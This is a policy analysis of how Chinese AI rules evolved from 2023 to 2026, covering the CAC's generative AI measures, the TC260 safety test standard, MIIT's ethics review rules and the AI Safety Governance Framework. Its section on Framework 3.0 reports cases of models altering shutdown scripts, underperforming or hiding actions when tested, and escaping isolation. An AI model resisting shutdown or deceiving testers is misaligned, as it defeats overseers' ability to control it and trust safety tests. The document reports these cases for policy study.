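The NDRC's presence on the list of issuing agencies is better evidence of its influence than its position there. After the CAC, the list follows the usual order of State Council departments, which places the NDRC before education, science, industry and the police. The same order puts the Ministry of Education third, ahead of MOST and MIIT, and nobody infers from this that it had more say over AI than they did.

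Sheehan traces the NDRC's reported coordinating role to the shock of ChatGPT, which appeared at the end of the Party's 2020–2022 crackdown on technology companies. The leadership never made the assignment formal or public. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's vice chairs leads an interagency working group, but he cannot confirm this and does not know how well the coordination works.

As partial support, Sheehan notes that the NDRC has been the second signatory on key regulations since mid-2023. The pattern has at least one exception, the labelling rule of March 2025. A coordinator could still influence a text without signing it. Singer and Sheehan describe attempts to set up one way to do this, a check on whether new regulations are consistent with macroeconomic policy. The check requires an assessment of how a rule would affect the economy, particularly business confidence. Such a check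 would give an economic planner some influence over the CAC's drafts.

The new articles on development also match the NDRC's work on computing and data. Article 6 promotes AI infrastructure, the shared use of computing power and the opening of public data. This overlap does not prove that NDRC officials wrote the article. Sun and Zeng expect MOST, MIIT and the NDRC to oversee the promotion of AI under the Measures, although Articles 5 and 6 do not name any agency.

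### Bargaining, lobbying and the Politburo

Angela Zhang bases her view that the other ministries acted as counterweights to the CAC mainly on the changes in the text and the list of signatories. Kawashima reaches a similar conclusion from much the same evidence. He presumes that the CAC, an agency focused on public opinion, wrote the draft with little regard for AI development, and that AI developers and other departments objected strongly. He also suggests that the Chinese military may have sided with the supporters of innovation, but his only evidence is AI's military value in the rivalry with the United States.

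The objections of companies and experts are better documented. About two weeks after the draft appeared, Renmin University in Beijing held a conference on regulating generative AI. Wu Mengyi, a Baidu vice president, said there that a duty of accuracy conflicted with how the technology works. She wanted regulators to focus first on illegal use. Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at CAICT, objected to blanket demands for truthful training data and output. Scholars elsewhere held roundtables and published proposals for specific changes. Singer and Sheehan report that large companies, particularly Baidu, quietly lobbied for similar changes. Baidu had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft.

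Companies' comments on the draft are not public, so *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023) infers their likely content from public statements. Sun and Zeng's later comparison attributes several changes to input from sources including Xiaomi, SenseTime, Megvii and research institutes affiliated with MIIT. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* also treats the softer duty on training data as part of a recurring dispute between developers and the government.

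Comments on the draft explain the changes to the clauses on accuracy and training data well. The objections came before the approval of May 23 and concerned the same words, and the final text replaced an impossible duty with a feasible one. The drafters may simply have learned from the comments. Cheng's role is harder to classify because CAICT belongs to MIIT, so her criticism may have been an expert's opinion, the ministry's position or both.

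Other changes did little for the companies that commented. The new Article 16 lists eight kinds of departments, including those for economic planning, education, science and industry, that are to supervise generative AI within their own powers. This gives each ministry a written claim to the field. The final text also adds the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which is closer to MOST's mission than to the CAC's, as a legal basis. These additions are the best textual evidence of bargaining, although a lead agency that wanted help with enforcement might have offered them without pressure.

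On April 28, while the comment period was still open, the Politburo, chaired by Xi, called for attention to the development of general-purpose AI, an environment that favours innovation, and attention to preventing risks. The official Q&A on the Interim Measures begins its explanation of why the rule was necessary by quoting this sentence. Kawashima thinks it very likely that the sentence was aimed at the draft, and he sees some significance in its placing development and innovation before risk.

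The leaders had economic reasons to change course. According to Carnegie, growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. American export controls also threatened the supply of advanced chips. Policy towards technology companies had already begun to soften in other areas. Kawashima found that competition authorities brought fewer prominent cases against digital platforms from 2022 onwards, after a burst of enforcement in 2021. He also notes that "tolerant and cautious", the phrase in Article 3, had described the lenient treatment of platforms before the crackdown. One would expect a similar change in an unrelated field if the leadership had set a new line.

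Still, Sheehan's view that top leaders leave the details of AI rules to others fits this case too. The Politburo told officials to favour development, but its one sentence did not specify whether to drop the fines, the ban on profiling or the clause on real names.

Singer and Sheehan suggest that the CAC may also have accepted looser rules partly because it had come to see chatbots as less of a threat. A chatbot gives each answer to one person, whereas a social media post can reach millions, so an occasional lapse about Taiwan or Tiananmen does less political harm. If so, the CAC conceded some points because they had become less important to it.

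These three causes most likely worked together. The Politburo made a softer rule politically necessary, and companies and experts supplied much of the wording on accuracy and data. Bargaining best explains why the text gave ministries supervisory powers and new tasks, and it may have reinforced the companies' demands. Bargaining is also the least visible of the three causes, and the case for it would be much weaker without Article 16 and the new signatures.

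### Filing, testing and penalties

Much of the CAC's power over generative AI depends on a filing procedure. Under Article 17, providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise society must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. The CAC reused its existing algorithm registry for these filings. Developers report which data they used and how they trained and deployed the algorithm, and submit a self-assessment of its security. The CAC then publishes a shorter version of the filing.

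The draft had required an assessment before any public launch. Article 17 omits the word "before", but the CAC kept the practice and, as Sheehan notes, backed it with technical standards for the tests. The most important is TC260's standard on security requirements. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* expresses doubt that the standard's stricter measures can be enforced in such a competitive industry.

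The tests follow the CAC's priorities. Kawashima cites a Financial Times report from July 2024 that officials tested models before public release to check whether they refused certain questions, including one about the events of 1989 in Tiananmen Square and one about whether Xi Jinping resembles Winnie the Pooh. Specialised CAC teams also audited companies, focusing heavily on how often their models responded appropriately to politically sensitive questions.

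The procedure works much like a licence. By September 4, 2023, less than three weeks after the rule took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and "received approval" to serve the public. Sun and Zeng could not tell whether the rule required all of them to file or some had filed as a precaution. The total reached 302 services by the end of 2024. The faster pace suggests companies had learned how to pass and the CAC had grown more confident in their content controls.

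An Asia Times article argued that oversight remained strong despite the softer text, and the filing system supports that view. In the final text, the CAC accepted weaker duties for companies and more supervising agencies, but it kept control over which chatbots reach the public and could use that control to set the standard in practice. Because companies seek approval before they have customers, the CAC rarely needs to punish them to make them comply.

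By 2026 the CAC was also punishing services already on the market. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), an automatically compiled news digest dated May 2, reports that the CAC penalized the apps CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina for violating the rules on labelling AI-generated content. It describes the action as a move from warnings to penalties. Article 12 of the Interim Measures requires labelling and refers to the deep synthesis rule. The joint labelling rule of 2025 added detail.

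Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site. That is 100 times the maximum that the CAC proposed in April 2023 and then dropped. Article 21 of the Interim Measures refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law, so some breaches may now cost a company far more than they would have under the stricter draft. The Interim Measures still do not cover models that companies use only internally.

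## The safety test standard for generative AI, 2023 to 2025

The Interim Measures require a security assessment but do not define what a model must achieve to pass it. TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, began setting those criteria about two months after the Measures took effect. It released the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), on October 11. The public had two weeks to comment, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The revised text of February 29, 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), is better known as TC260-003. It was a TC260 technical document, a category that ranks below a national standard.

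TC260 then set out to turn the document into a national standard. The draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), appeared in May 2024 and was open for comment until July 22. The two administrations issued the final text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as GB/T 45654-2025 on April 25, 2025, and it took effect on November 1.

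The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, but *AI Safety in China #21* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI, calls it a de facto requirement. Providers must submit documentation such as keyword libraries and evaluation datasets when they file with the CAC.

### How the test works

All four versions list 31 risks in five categories. Eight risks are violations of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to spreading false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial offences such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to sensitive services such as medical information or automatic control.

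The company writes its own test, which must have at least 2,000 questions. It needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two categories, core values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14 risks. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three quarters of them in the first two categories. The company can distribute the rest as it likes, and should update the question bank monthly. It also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering.

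The headings are broad, so companies have to work out what belongs under them. The sample questions China Media Project examined treat human rights advocacy as a potential threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible forms of "terrorism and extremism".

Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website, the company checks a sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company must not collect from that source. It repeats the check after collection, then tests the training data as a whole and finally the model's answers.

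| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96 percent free of the 31 risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of the data | 98 percent free of the 31 risks |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90 percent free of the 31 risks |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90 percent free of the 31 risks |
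| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5 percent refused |

One refusal test checks that the model refuses questions it should refuse, and the other checks that it answers questions it should answer. The company draws the sample for each test from a separate bank of at least 500 questions. The questions that the model should answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health, so a chatbot that refuses every question about Chinese politics fails.

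These pass marks have stayed the same since October 2023, but their formal status has changed. TC260-003 included them in its main text, and the draft national standard moved them to an appendix "for reference". The final version moved the 90 percent pass mark for answers back into the main text and left the others in the appendix.

The company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside evaluator. Under TC260-003, at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, must sign an in-house report. A company that misses a requirement must explain why, and its overall result is "partially meets". The text does not specify whether the CAC must then reject the filing, so the decision is left to the regulator.

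### A model that fails and then passes

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot under the final standard. Reviewers read its answers to 1,000 questions from the main bank and find 46 unacceptable, so 95.4 percent pass. Software flags 71 answers in a second sample of 1,000, so 92.9 percent pass. Both results are above 90 percent. The chatbot also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96 percent.

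But the chatbot also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, including harmless ones about Chinese history. That is 7 percent, above the limit of 5 percent, or 15 questions. The assessment method in the appendix requires a chatbot to pass every part of the output test, so this one fails. The company retrains it to be less cautious. In the next round it refuses 12 of the questions it should answer and 286 forbidden ones, one more than the minimum of 285, and passes.

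Suppose the same chatbot gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. The 31 risks do not include help with weapons, and the company has no duty to test for it. A careful company could include questions about weapons under terrorism or under "other content prohibited by laws". If it put 20 of these questions in a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. Even if the chatbot answered all ten, its pass rate would fall by only one percentage point, and it would still pass easily.

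An average of this kind makes sense for political content, where one bad answer does limited damage, but it is a poor measure of a danger where one helpful answer to the wrong person could be enough to cause serious harm.

### The sentence on long-term risks

TC260-003 contained one sentence on such dangers, which had no equivalent in the October 2023 draft. It required providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. It also required them to focus on the risk that people could use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

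In the months between the two versions, frontier risk became more prominent in Chinese politics and science. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes several events from this period. In October 2023, Xi Jinping introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for AI to remain under human control. A few weeks later, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI at a summit in Britain. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, co-wrote a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. Sheehan does not link these events to the standard, but they plausibly explain why the drafters thought of adding the sentence.

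The sentence on these risks was mandatory, since the Chinese original of TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024) uses *ying* (应, "shall") rather than the *yi* (宜, "should") of its recommendations. However, the sentence is in chapter 4, on general provisions, and companies only had to assess their compliance with chapters 5 to 8. The standard sets no test questions, pass mark or duty to report for this sentence. Ng of Concordia AI also noted the lack of concrete testing requirements for these risks in a talk titled *AI Policy in China*.

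The October draft had required companies to assess every provision of the document. TC260 narrowed that requirement in the same revision that added the sentence on deception, self-replication and weapons. Under the old rule, each company would have had to explain in its report how it was dealing with those risks. TC260 may only have been tidying the document, since the first four chapters, which it dropped from the assessment, otherwise consist mostly of definitions and statements of purpose.

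TC260 removed the sentence less than three months after publishing it. Its draft national standard replaced the general provisions with an overview of the issues that services "currently face", such as cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The final version has no overview chapter and does not mention deception, self-replication or weapons of mass destruction.

| Version | Status | Sentence on long-term risks |
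|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Draft of a committee document | Absent |
| TC260-003, February 2024 | Committee document used for filing | Present and mandatory, but outside the assessment |
| May 2024 | Draft national standard | Absent |
| GB/T 45654-2025, April 2025 | Recommended national standard, a de facto requirement | Absent |

Concordia AI came to the same conclusion. It found that the final standard and two companion standards, on training data and data annotation, cover risks in models already in use but not emerging frontier risks. It also noted that the draft had omitted the reference in TC260-003 and that the final standard did not restore it.

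A few additions in the final text are somewhat relevant to advanced models. Providers must regularly check their models for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and fix any they find. They must also have emergency measures for their models, a requirement that first appeared in the May 2024 draft. Both requirements were presumably written with ordinary cybersecurity in mind. Checking for planted triggers does not show whether a model deceives users without one.

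This is the first of the cases in which the later of two published texts demonstrably gives frontier risk less weight than the earlier one. The practical loss was small, because no company had ever had to test for these dangers, but the missed opportunity may matter more. Ng argued that regulators who became worried about biological weapons could simply ask developers to add the subject to their self-assessments. The filing procedure would still allow this, but the standard that companies follow no longer gives them any reason to expect it.

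### The drafters and their influence

TC260-003 lists 35 drafting organisations, and the final standard lists 41. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to MIIT and houses TC260's secretariat, comes first on both lists. CNCERT, the cyber incident centre under the CAC, is near the top of both. Institutes under the police, the NDRC and the market regulator also took part. Agencies that negotiate over ministry rules were therefore also represented in the drafting, by technical staff.

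Companies that have to pass the test also helped write it. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and iFlytek are on both lists of contributors. Zhipu, SenseTime and Baichuan are only on the first, and DeepSeek, Kuaishou and 01.AI only on the second. According to China Media Project, ten of the 17 companies that signed the safety pledge of December 2024 contributed to the standards.

People who knew about frontier risk were involved throughout, so a lack of expertise does not explain why the sentence disappeared. Shanghai AI Laboratory is among the drafters of TC260-003, and the closely linked Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center is among those of the final standard. Yang Min, dean of computer science at Fudan University, is a named drafter of both. Concordia AI describes a 2025 project led by Yang that found that more capable models are more likely to behave better when they recognise a safety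 test.

Other changes clearly suited developers. The October 2023 draft stated that a model's output "shall not contain erroneous content", although the CAC had abandoned an almost identical demand in the Interim Measures three months earlier. TC260-003 replaced the draft's requirement with a duty to take technical measures that reduce errors. The same draft barred providers from using foundation models not filed with the authorities. TC260-003 limited this ban to third-party models, and the draft national standard dropped it.

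In the companion standard on data annotation, the required share of safety annotations fell from 30 percent in the draft to 3 percent in the final version, although the final version added a minimum of 200 data points per risk. These changes fit pressure from companies better than a dispute between ministries, because they reduce costs and give no agency new powers.

The removal of the sentence on long-term risks is harder to explain in this way. The sentence had put almost no burden on companies, although their lawyers may have disliked a vague duty to watch for weapons and self-replicating AI. Comments on the draft national standard cannot explain the removal, because the sentence was already missing when the public first saw that draft. The removal also did not protect any agency's powers or give any agency a new task.

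A change in the leadership's position is also unlikely to explain the deletion. The Third Plenum called for AI safety supervision two months later. If drafters had simply been following the leadership, they could have restored the sentence before April 2025.

The change of format may be a better explanation. Unlike TC260-003, the draft and final national standards state that they follow the official rules for writing standards. A general call for vigilance fits badly in a document whose provisions an assessor must mark as compliant or non-compliant. The drafters may have removed it because they had no test to put in its place.

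They do not seem to have regarded this as an important change. TC260's secretariat briefed companies on the planned national standards on April 28, 2024, and encouraged them to join pilot trials. SESEC (2024), a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that the secretariat highlighted the most significant changes in the latest draft. SESEC does not mention the sentence, and says the version published for comment in May had no major changes.

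TC260 may also have decided to address frontier risk in other documents. Its advisory AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 covered the subject at length, and its draft plan of January 2025 proposed separate standards on loss of control (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). The drafts and the lists of drafters do not show who proposed the deletion or whether any one agency was responsible for it.

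## Ethics review of AI research, 2023 to 2026

The CAC's rules and TC260's test apply to services that a company offers to the public. Separate rules apply earlier, while an AI project is still research. In September 2023, two months after the Interim Measures excluded research from their scope, MOST and nine other bodies issued the Trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (2023). They cover all of science and extend to AI a requirement familiar from medicine, that a committee approve a project before it starts.

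The ethics review measures create duties, but their legal rank is low. MOST issued them with a notice, whereas the CAC issued the Interim Measures by formal order, as the Legislation Law requires for ministry rules. The ethics review measures therefore probably count as an administrative document, which ranks below ministry rules. They contain no fines of their own and leave penalties to other laws.

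### Committees and expert panels

Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing their own work. Under Article 4, an organisation working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must have an ethics committee if its research touches "ethically sensitive" fields, a term the measures do not define. The committee needs at least seven members, including experts in ethics and law and someone from outside the organisation. It normally has 30 days to decide, and two thirds of the members present must agree. It then checks approved projects, generally at least once a year.

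Seven listed activities need a second review. A provincial authority or a ministry appoints at least five experts, none of them from the original committee, to check whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable. Four of the seven activities are biomedical, such as putting human stem cells into animal embryos. The other three concern AI:

1. developing human-machine fusion systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, life or health;
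2. developing algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness;
3. developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks.

### How the lead passed to MIIT

By the time MOST issued these measures, the 2023 reorganisation had made it the office of the Party's revived Central Science and Technology Commission. Sheehan writes that the ministry also gave up side tasks such as agricultural research to focus on strategy, technological "chokepoints" and reform of the research system. People in China describe the ministry to him as "the OSTP of China", after the White House science office. According to the notice issuing the 2023 measures, the commission approved them while MOST was serving as its office.

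Article 53 of the 2023 measures allowed other ministries to write versions for their own fields, and MIIT led the one for AI. The public could comment on the draft from August 7 to September 22, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence*. CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), lists eleven bodies as authors, starting with MIIT, the CAC, the NDRC and MOST, in that order. Neither the CAC nor the NDRC had signed the 2023 measures.

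Sheehan notes that MOST led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews, but that MIIT took over when officials wrote the rule for AI. The public record does not show whether MOST resisted. It may have been glad to let another ministry supervise company committees, since it had invited other ministries to write such rules and now mainly advises the leadership. MOST still guides science ethics nationally, runs the registration platform for committees and listed projects, and decides with MIIT which AI activities need expert review. In 2023, however, MOST alone controlled the list of activities needing such review and the interpretation of the rules.

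MIIT and nine other institutions released the final text on April 2, 2026, about eight months after the draft. The list of signatories in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* shows that the Ministry of Education had joined, while the culture ministry and the financial regulator had dropped out. The CAC fell from second to eighth on the list, which probably means little because the names after MIIT's again follow the usual official order.

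### From draft to final text

*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, describes the final measures as largely in line with the draft. But some of the differences matter for advanced AI.

| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committees (Article 9) | Required of organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" | Required in accordance with Article 4 of the 2023 measures |
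| Outside service centres (Article 11) | Review, training and advice | Also expert review, but not both reviews of the same project |
| Applicant's risk assessment (Article 12) | Risks from intended use, misuse and abuse | Risks from expected use; new monitoring and early-warning measures |
| Penalties (Article 32) | Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and other rules | Also names the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |
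| AI activities needing expert review | The three from 2023 | The same three |

The final Article 9 seems to have replaced an exception for organisations with few resources with one for research that is not ethically sensitive. The draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", in AI Safety in China's translation, and a small company could have used this condition to argue that it could not afford one. The final article drops the condition but refers back to Article 4 of the 2023 measures, where the duty depends on whether the research is ethically sensitive. Article 12 also still provides for organisations without a committee. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* therefore seems to overstate the change when it concludes that every university, research institution and company developing AI must now have one. The largest developers gained no new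 duty from the change, since they could hardly have claimed under the draft that they lacked the means.

Organisations without a suitable committee can send their projects to a service centre, which a local authority or ministry sets up within an existing institution. The draft already allowed authorities to delegate the expert review to such a centre, but did not stop the centre from checking its own first decision. The new conflict-of-interest rule forbids this, though a centre may still advise a company and then review its project.

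The deletion of "misuse and abuse" matters most for frontier risk. Using a model to design a weapon or break into a network is misuse, so the draft would have given developers a reason to consider both before starting a project. The final text only requires them to assess what could go wrong in the expected application. A committee can still ask about misuse, because the measures cover threats to public order and to life and health, but the applicant does not have to raise it.

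The published draft contained language that could have covered severe risks, and the next version dropped it, as happened with TC260's sentence on long-term risks. The loss is less direct here because the draft never mentioned weapons or cyberattacks. The deletion spares applicants an open-ended task and gives no agency new powers, which fits pressure from companies or second thoughts among the drafters better than a dispute between ministries.

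The change to the penalties suggests the opposite. The three added laws fall largely within the CAC's field, and the CAC may have asked for them to be included. They mostly punish breaches of their own provisions, though, so a company that skips an ethics review but handles its data properly may not violate any of them.

### Would training a frontier model need expert review?

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou plans to train a general-purpose model more capable than any it has built before. The measures set no threshold for computing power or capability, so the project's size alone would not trigger a review. The company must first decide whether the work could pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. It would be hard to argue that a model of this kind could not, so the company's committee would then review the project.

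The committee must ask whether the model can cope with extreme conditions and interference, whether users can control and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the company has plans for monitoring and emergencies. These questions come closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the Interim Measures or TC260's test. But the question about control concerns users, and a model may not have users yet when it causes harm during training or internal testing. The non-binding ethical norms that MOST's expert committee issued in 2021 went further, calling for people to be able to halt a system at any time.

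The committee also judges whether the project is on the list for expert review. The category of human-machine fusion seems to refer to brain implants or wearable devices, so a general-purpose language model fits it poorly, though a companion chatbot might be closer. The category of highly autonomous systems covers those built for risky settings, such as driving or medical treatment. A model without a fixed purpose would probably fall outside it, but an agent the company designs to find and exploit software flaws might fall within it, because the Chinese term for "safety risks" also covers security risks.

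The most likely trigger is the ability to mobilise public opinion, which is similar to the Interim Measures' criterion for security assessments. If the company intends the model for a public chatbot, developing it probably falls into this category. But it would qualify because of the model's political influence, so a model that could help make a pathogen but had little influence on opinion would not qualify on that ground.

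Even then, the company may be able to skip the second review. Article 26 waives it for work on deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms and generative AI services where regulators already require registration, filing or approval and consider ethics as part of that process. The 2023 measures had a similar exception, but it gave only administrative approval as an example and named none of these fields. MIIT's version also omits a sentence from the 2023 measures that required the approving authorities to carry out their ethics duties strictly. In its official explanation of MIIT's measures, the ministry's science and technology department presents the waiver as a way to reduce companies' compliance burden.

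The waiver also protects the CAC. Without it, a panel appointed by a province or another ministry could object to a chatbot that the CAC was prepared to accept. The waiver is better evidence of bargaining than the order of the signatures, because it preserves a co-signer's existing procedure. It was already in the draft, which the CAC had co-authored, so any bargain over it came before the public consultation.

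Accepting a CAC filing in place of expert review weakens oversight of frontier risk. The filing process mostly checks a finished model's answers for forbidden content, while an expert panel could in principle question a project before training. Article 26 does not specify whether a developer can skip expert review by relying on a future filing. If developers can, the content test replaces the only outside check at the research stage.

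If the company keeps the model for internal use, it has no public service to file, so the waiver probably does not apply. But a model that the public cannot use is also less likely to count as able to mobilise opinion, so it would probably get only the first review, from the company's own committee, which is still more than the Interim Measures require.

An expert review would also have limits. The company submits its research plan, algorithms, data sources, testing methods and risk assessment, and the panel examines the committee's opinion on them. Nobody has to test the model for dangerous capabilities. Under the 2023 measures, which govern the panel's work, a reasonable opinion also considers the needs of technological development. Central state-owned enterprises apply to a ministry, but private companies apply to their province. According to Lee, many local officials favor speed, so a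 provincial authority may be reluctant to obstruct a prominent local developer.

### Reviews, standards and MIIT's institutes

The change of lead agency altered the reviews less than the system around them. The three AI activities on the list, the 30-day limits and the intervals between follow-up checks all come from MOST's measures. In *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), Wei Yiming, an expert on industry and information technology, calls the new text an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing framework. MOST had not put frontier models on its list either, and MIIT's own draft had introduced the reference to misuse that was later removed.

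MIIT's influence is clearer in the purpose of the rules and in the services they create. The 2023 measures aimed to control ethical risks and promote responsible innovation. The 2026 measures add the healthy development of the AI industry as an aim, and place a chapter on services and promotion before any duty to review. MOST's text mentioned review centres in only one sentence, as an idea to explore. MIIT's version gives them staff, procedures and a role in both stages of review.

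MIIT's own institutes are likely to do much of this work. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan to develop supporting standards on risk assessment, committees, service centres, review procedures and reviewers' skills. CAICT, which also tests models, has said it will explore setting up a service centre. It could therefore help write the standard for such centres, run one, and review projects by companies that its parent ministry is supposed to promote. The conflict-of-interest rule does not cover this, because it only prevents a centre from doing both reviews of the same project.

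There is a practical case for using these institutes, since few organisations have people who can assess a training plan and a small company may not be able to staff a committee. The measures also require centres to employ full-time specialists and accept government supervision. Still, the arrangement clearly suits MIIT, and how serious the reviews are will depend largely on standards that the institutes have yet to write.

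MIIT began trying out the system within weeks. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the programme starts in provinces and cities with national pilot zones for the AI industry. Its tasks include setting up committees and service centres, turning experience from reviews into technical standards, and building a national network to monitor ethical risks. In August 2026, MIIT said it was organising reviews and services in several cities, the Beijing News reported. Xinhua cites algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the risks that prompted the programme, and MIIT's explanation of the measures names discrimination and deepfakes, but neither mentions loss of control or weapons.

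The CAC has not left AI ethics entirely to MIIT. On April 29, 2026, four weeks after the release of the final measures, Yicai reported in a headline that the CAC would publish its own guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications.

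## The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest account of frontier risk from the CAC's side, but it creates no duties. TC260 published it in September 2024 and has released a new version every September since. It lists the dangers of AI, pairs them with countermeasures, and advises developers, providers and users. Each version has described severe risks more concretely than the last.

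### What the three versions contain

The stated purpose of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers.

The drafters sorted risks into three types. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as bias in training data. Application risks come from its use, such as helping malicious actors learn about nuclear or biochemical weapons. Derivative risks are indirect effects on society, from job losses to an extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware and escapes human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 of the framework to a declaration and version 2.0, released in September 2025, to an instruction manual.

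*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds that version 2.0 discusses catastrophic risks in more depth than version 1.0. The drafters warned that extremists could learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons through AI systems that retrieve documents before they answer, and proposed keeping sensitive data on such weapons out of training. A new appendix on trustworthy AI lists loss of control first and calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages. The drafters also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes.

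TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns about self-improving AI in its preface. It says that models already show signs of optimising and improving themselves at an accelerating pace. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control.

A box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour" describes cases from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after users ordered them to shut down. Others recognised that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. In a few cases, models trying to raise their test scores broke out of isolation and entered real systems. The drafters see this behaviour as a challenge to people's ability to control and interrupt a model, and to the validity of safety tests. The point about testing also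 applies to TC260's own standard for chatbots, whose pass marks rely on a model answering an assessor as it would answer anyone else.

Version 3.0 has a separate section on cyberattacks. It says that attackers can now run complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that defences that depend on fixed rules may fail. It also describes an agent that has a legitimate task but decides by itself to attack another system to complete it. According to the framework, this could cause large incidents without warning.

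A nine-page appendix sets out a risk management framework for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It is much longer than the appendices on risk grading and trustworthy AI. The main text groups agent risks under permissions, planning, tools and memory. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, attributed the new emphasis to the shift from models that answer questions to agents that act.

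| Version | Organiser of the drafting | Main content on severe risks | Open models and risk grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 9, 2024 | TC260 | Access to weapons knowledge; AI escaping human control as an extreme scenario | No grading scheme |
| 2.0, September 15, 2025 | CNCERT | Removal of weapons data from training; circuit breakers; human control as a principle of trustworthy AI | First discussion of misuse of open models; grading by three factors |
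| 3.0, September 14, 2026 | TC260, with two CAC bodies | Self-improvement; resistance to shutdown; deception of testers; cyberattacks started by agents | Removable safeguards; appendix on grading |

The last of the five principles in version 3.0 is "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control". It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. But the chapter on principles opens by making innovation and development the "first priority", with risk prevention as the starting point and ultimate aim of governance. The same sentence calls for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic risks. It gives no rule for cases in which development and risk prevention conflict, so a developer that wants to launch quickly and an official who wants to delay the launch could both cite it.

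The drafters recommend tools that lean towards development. One is the regulatory sandbox, a controlled trial in which authorities tolerate mistakes. Companies would otherwise assess themselves, outside bodies would verify the results, and regulators would do spot checks, according to an official quoted in a state television report, 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

### Drafters and audience

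The CAC guided the work throughout, but different bodies under it took the lead. CNCERT organised version 2.0, whose acknowledgements include leading technical organisations close to the government, research laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the announcement on the CAC's WeChat account, names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre, and refers to the other institutes and companies only in general terms.

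The announcement mentions no other ministry. MIIT may still have influenced the text somewhat through TC260's secretariat, but neither MIIT nor the NDRC had to sign it.

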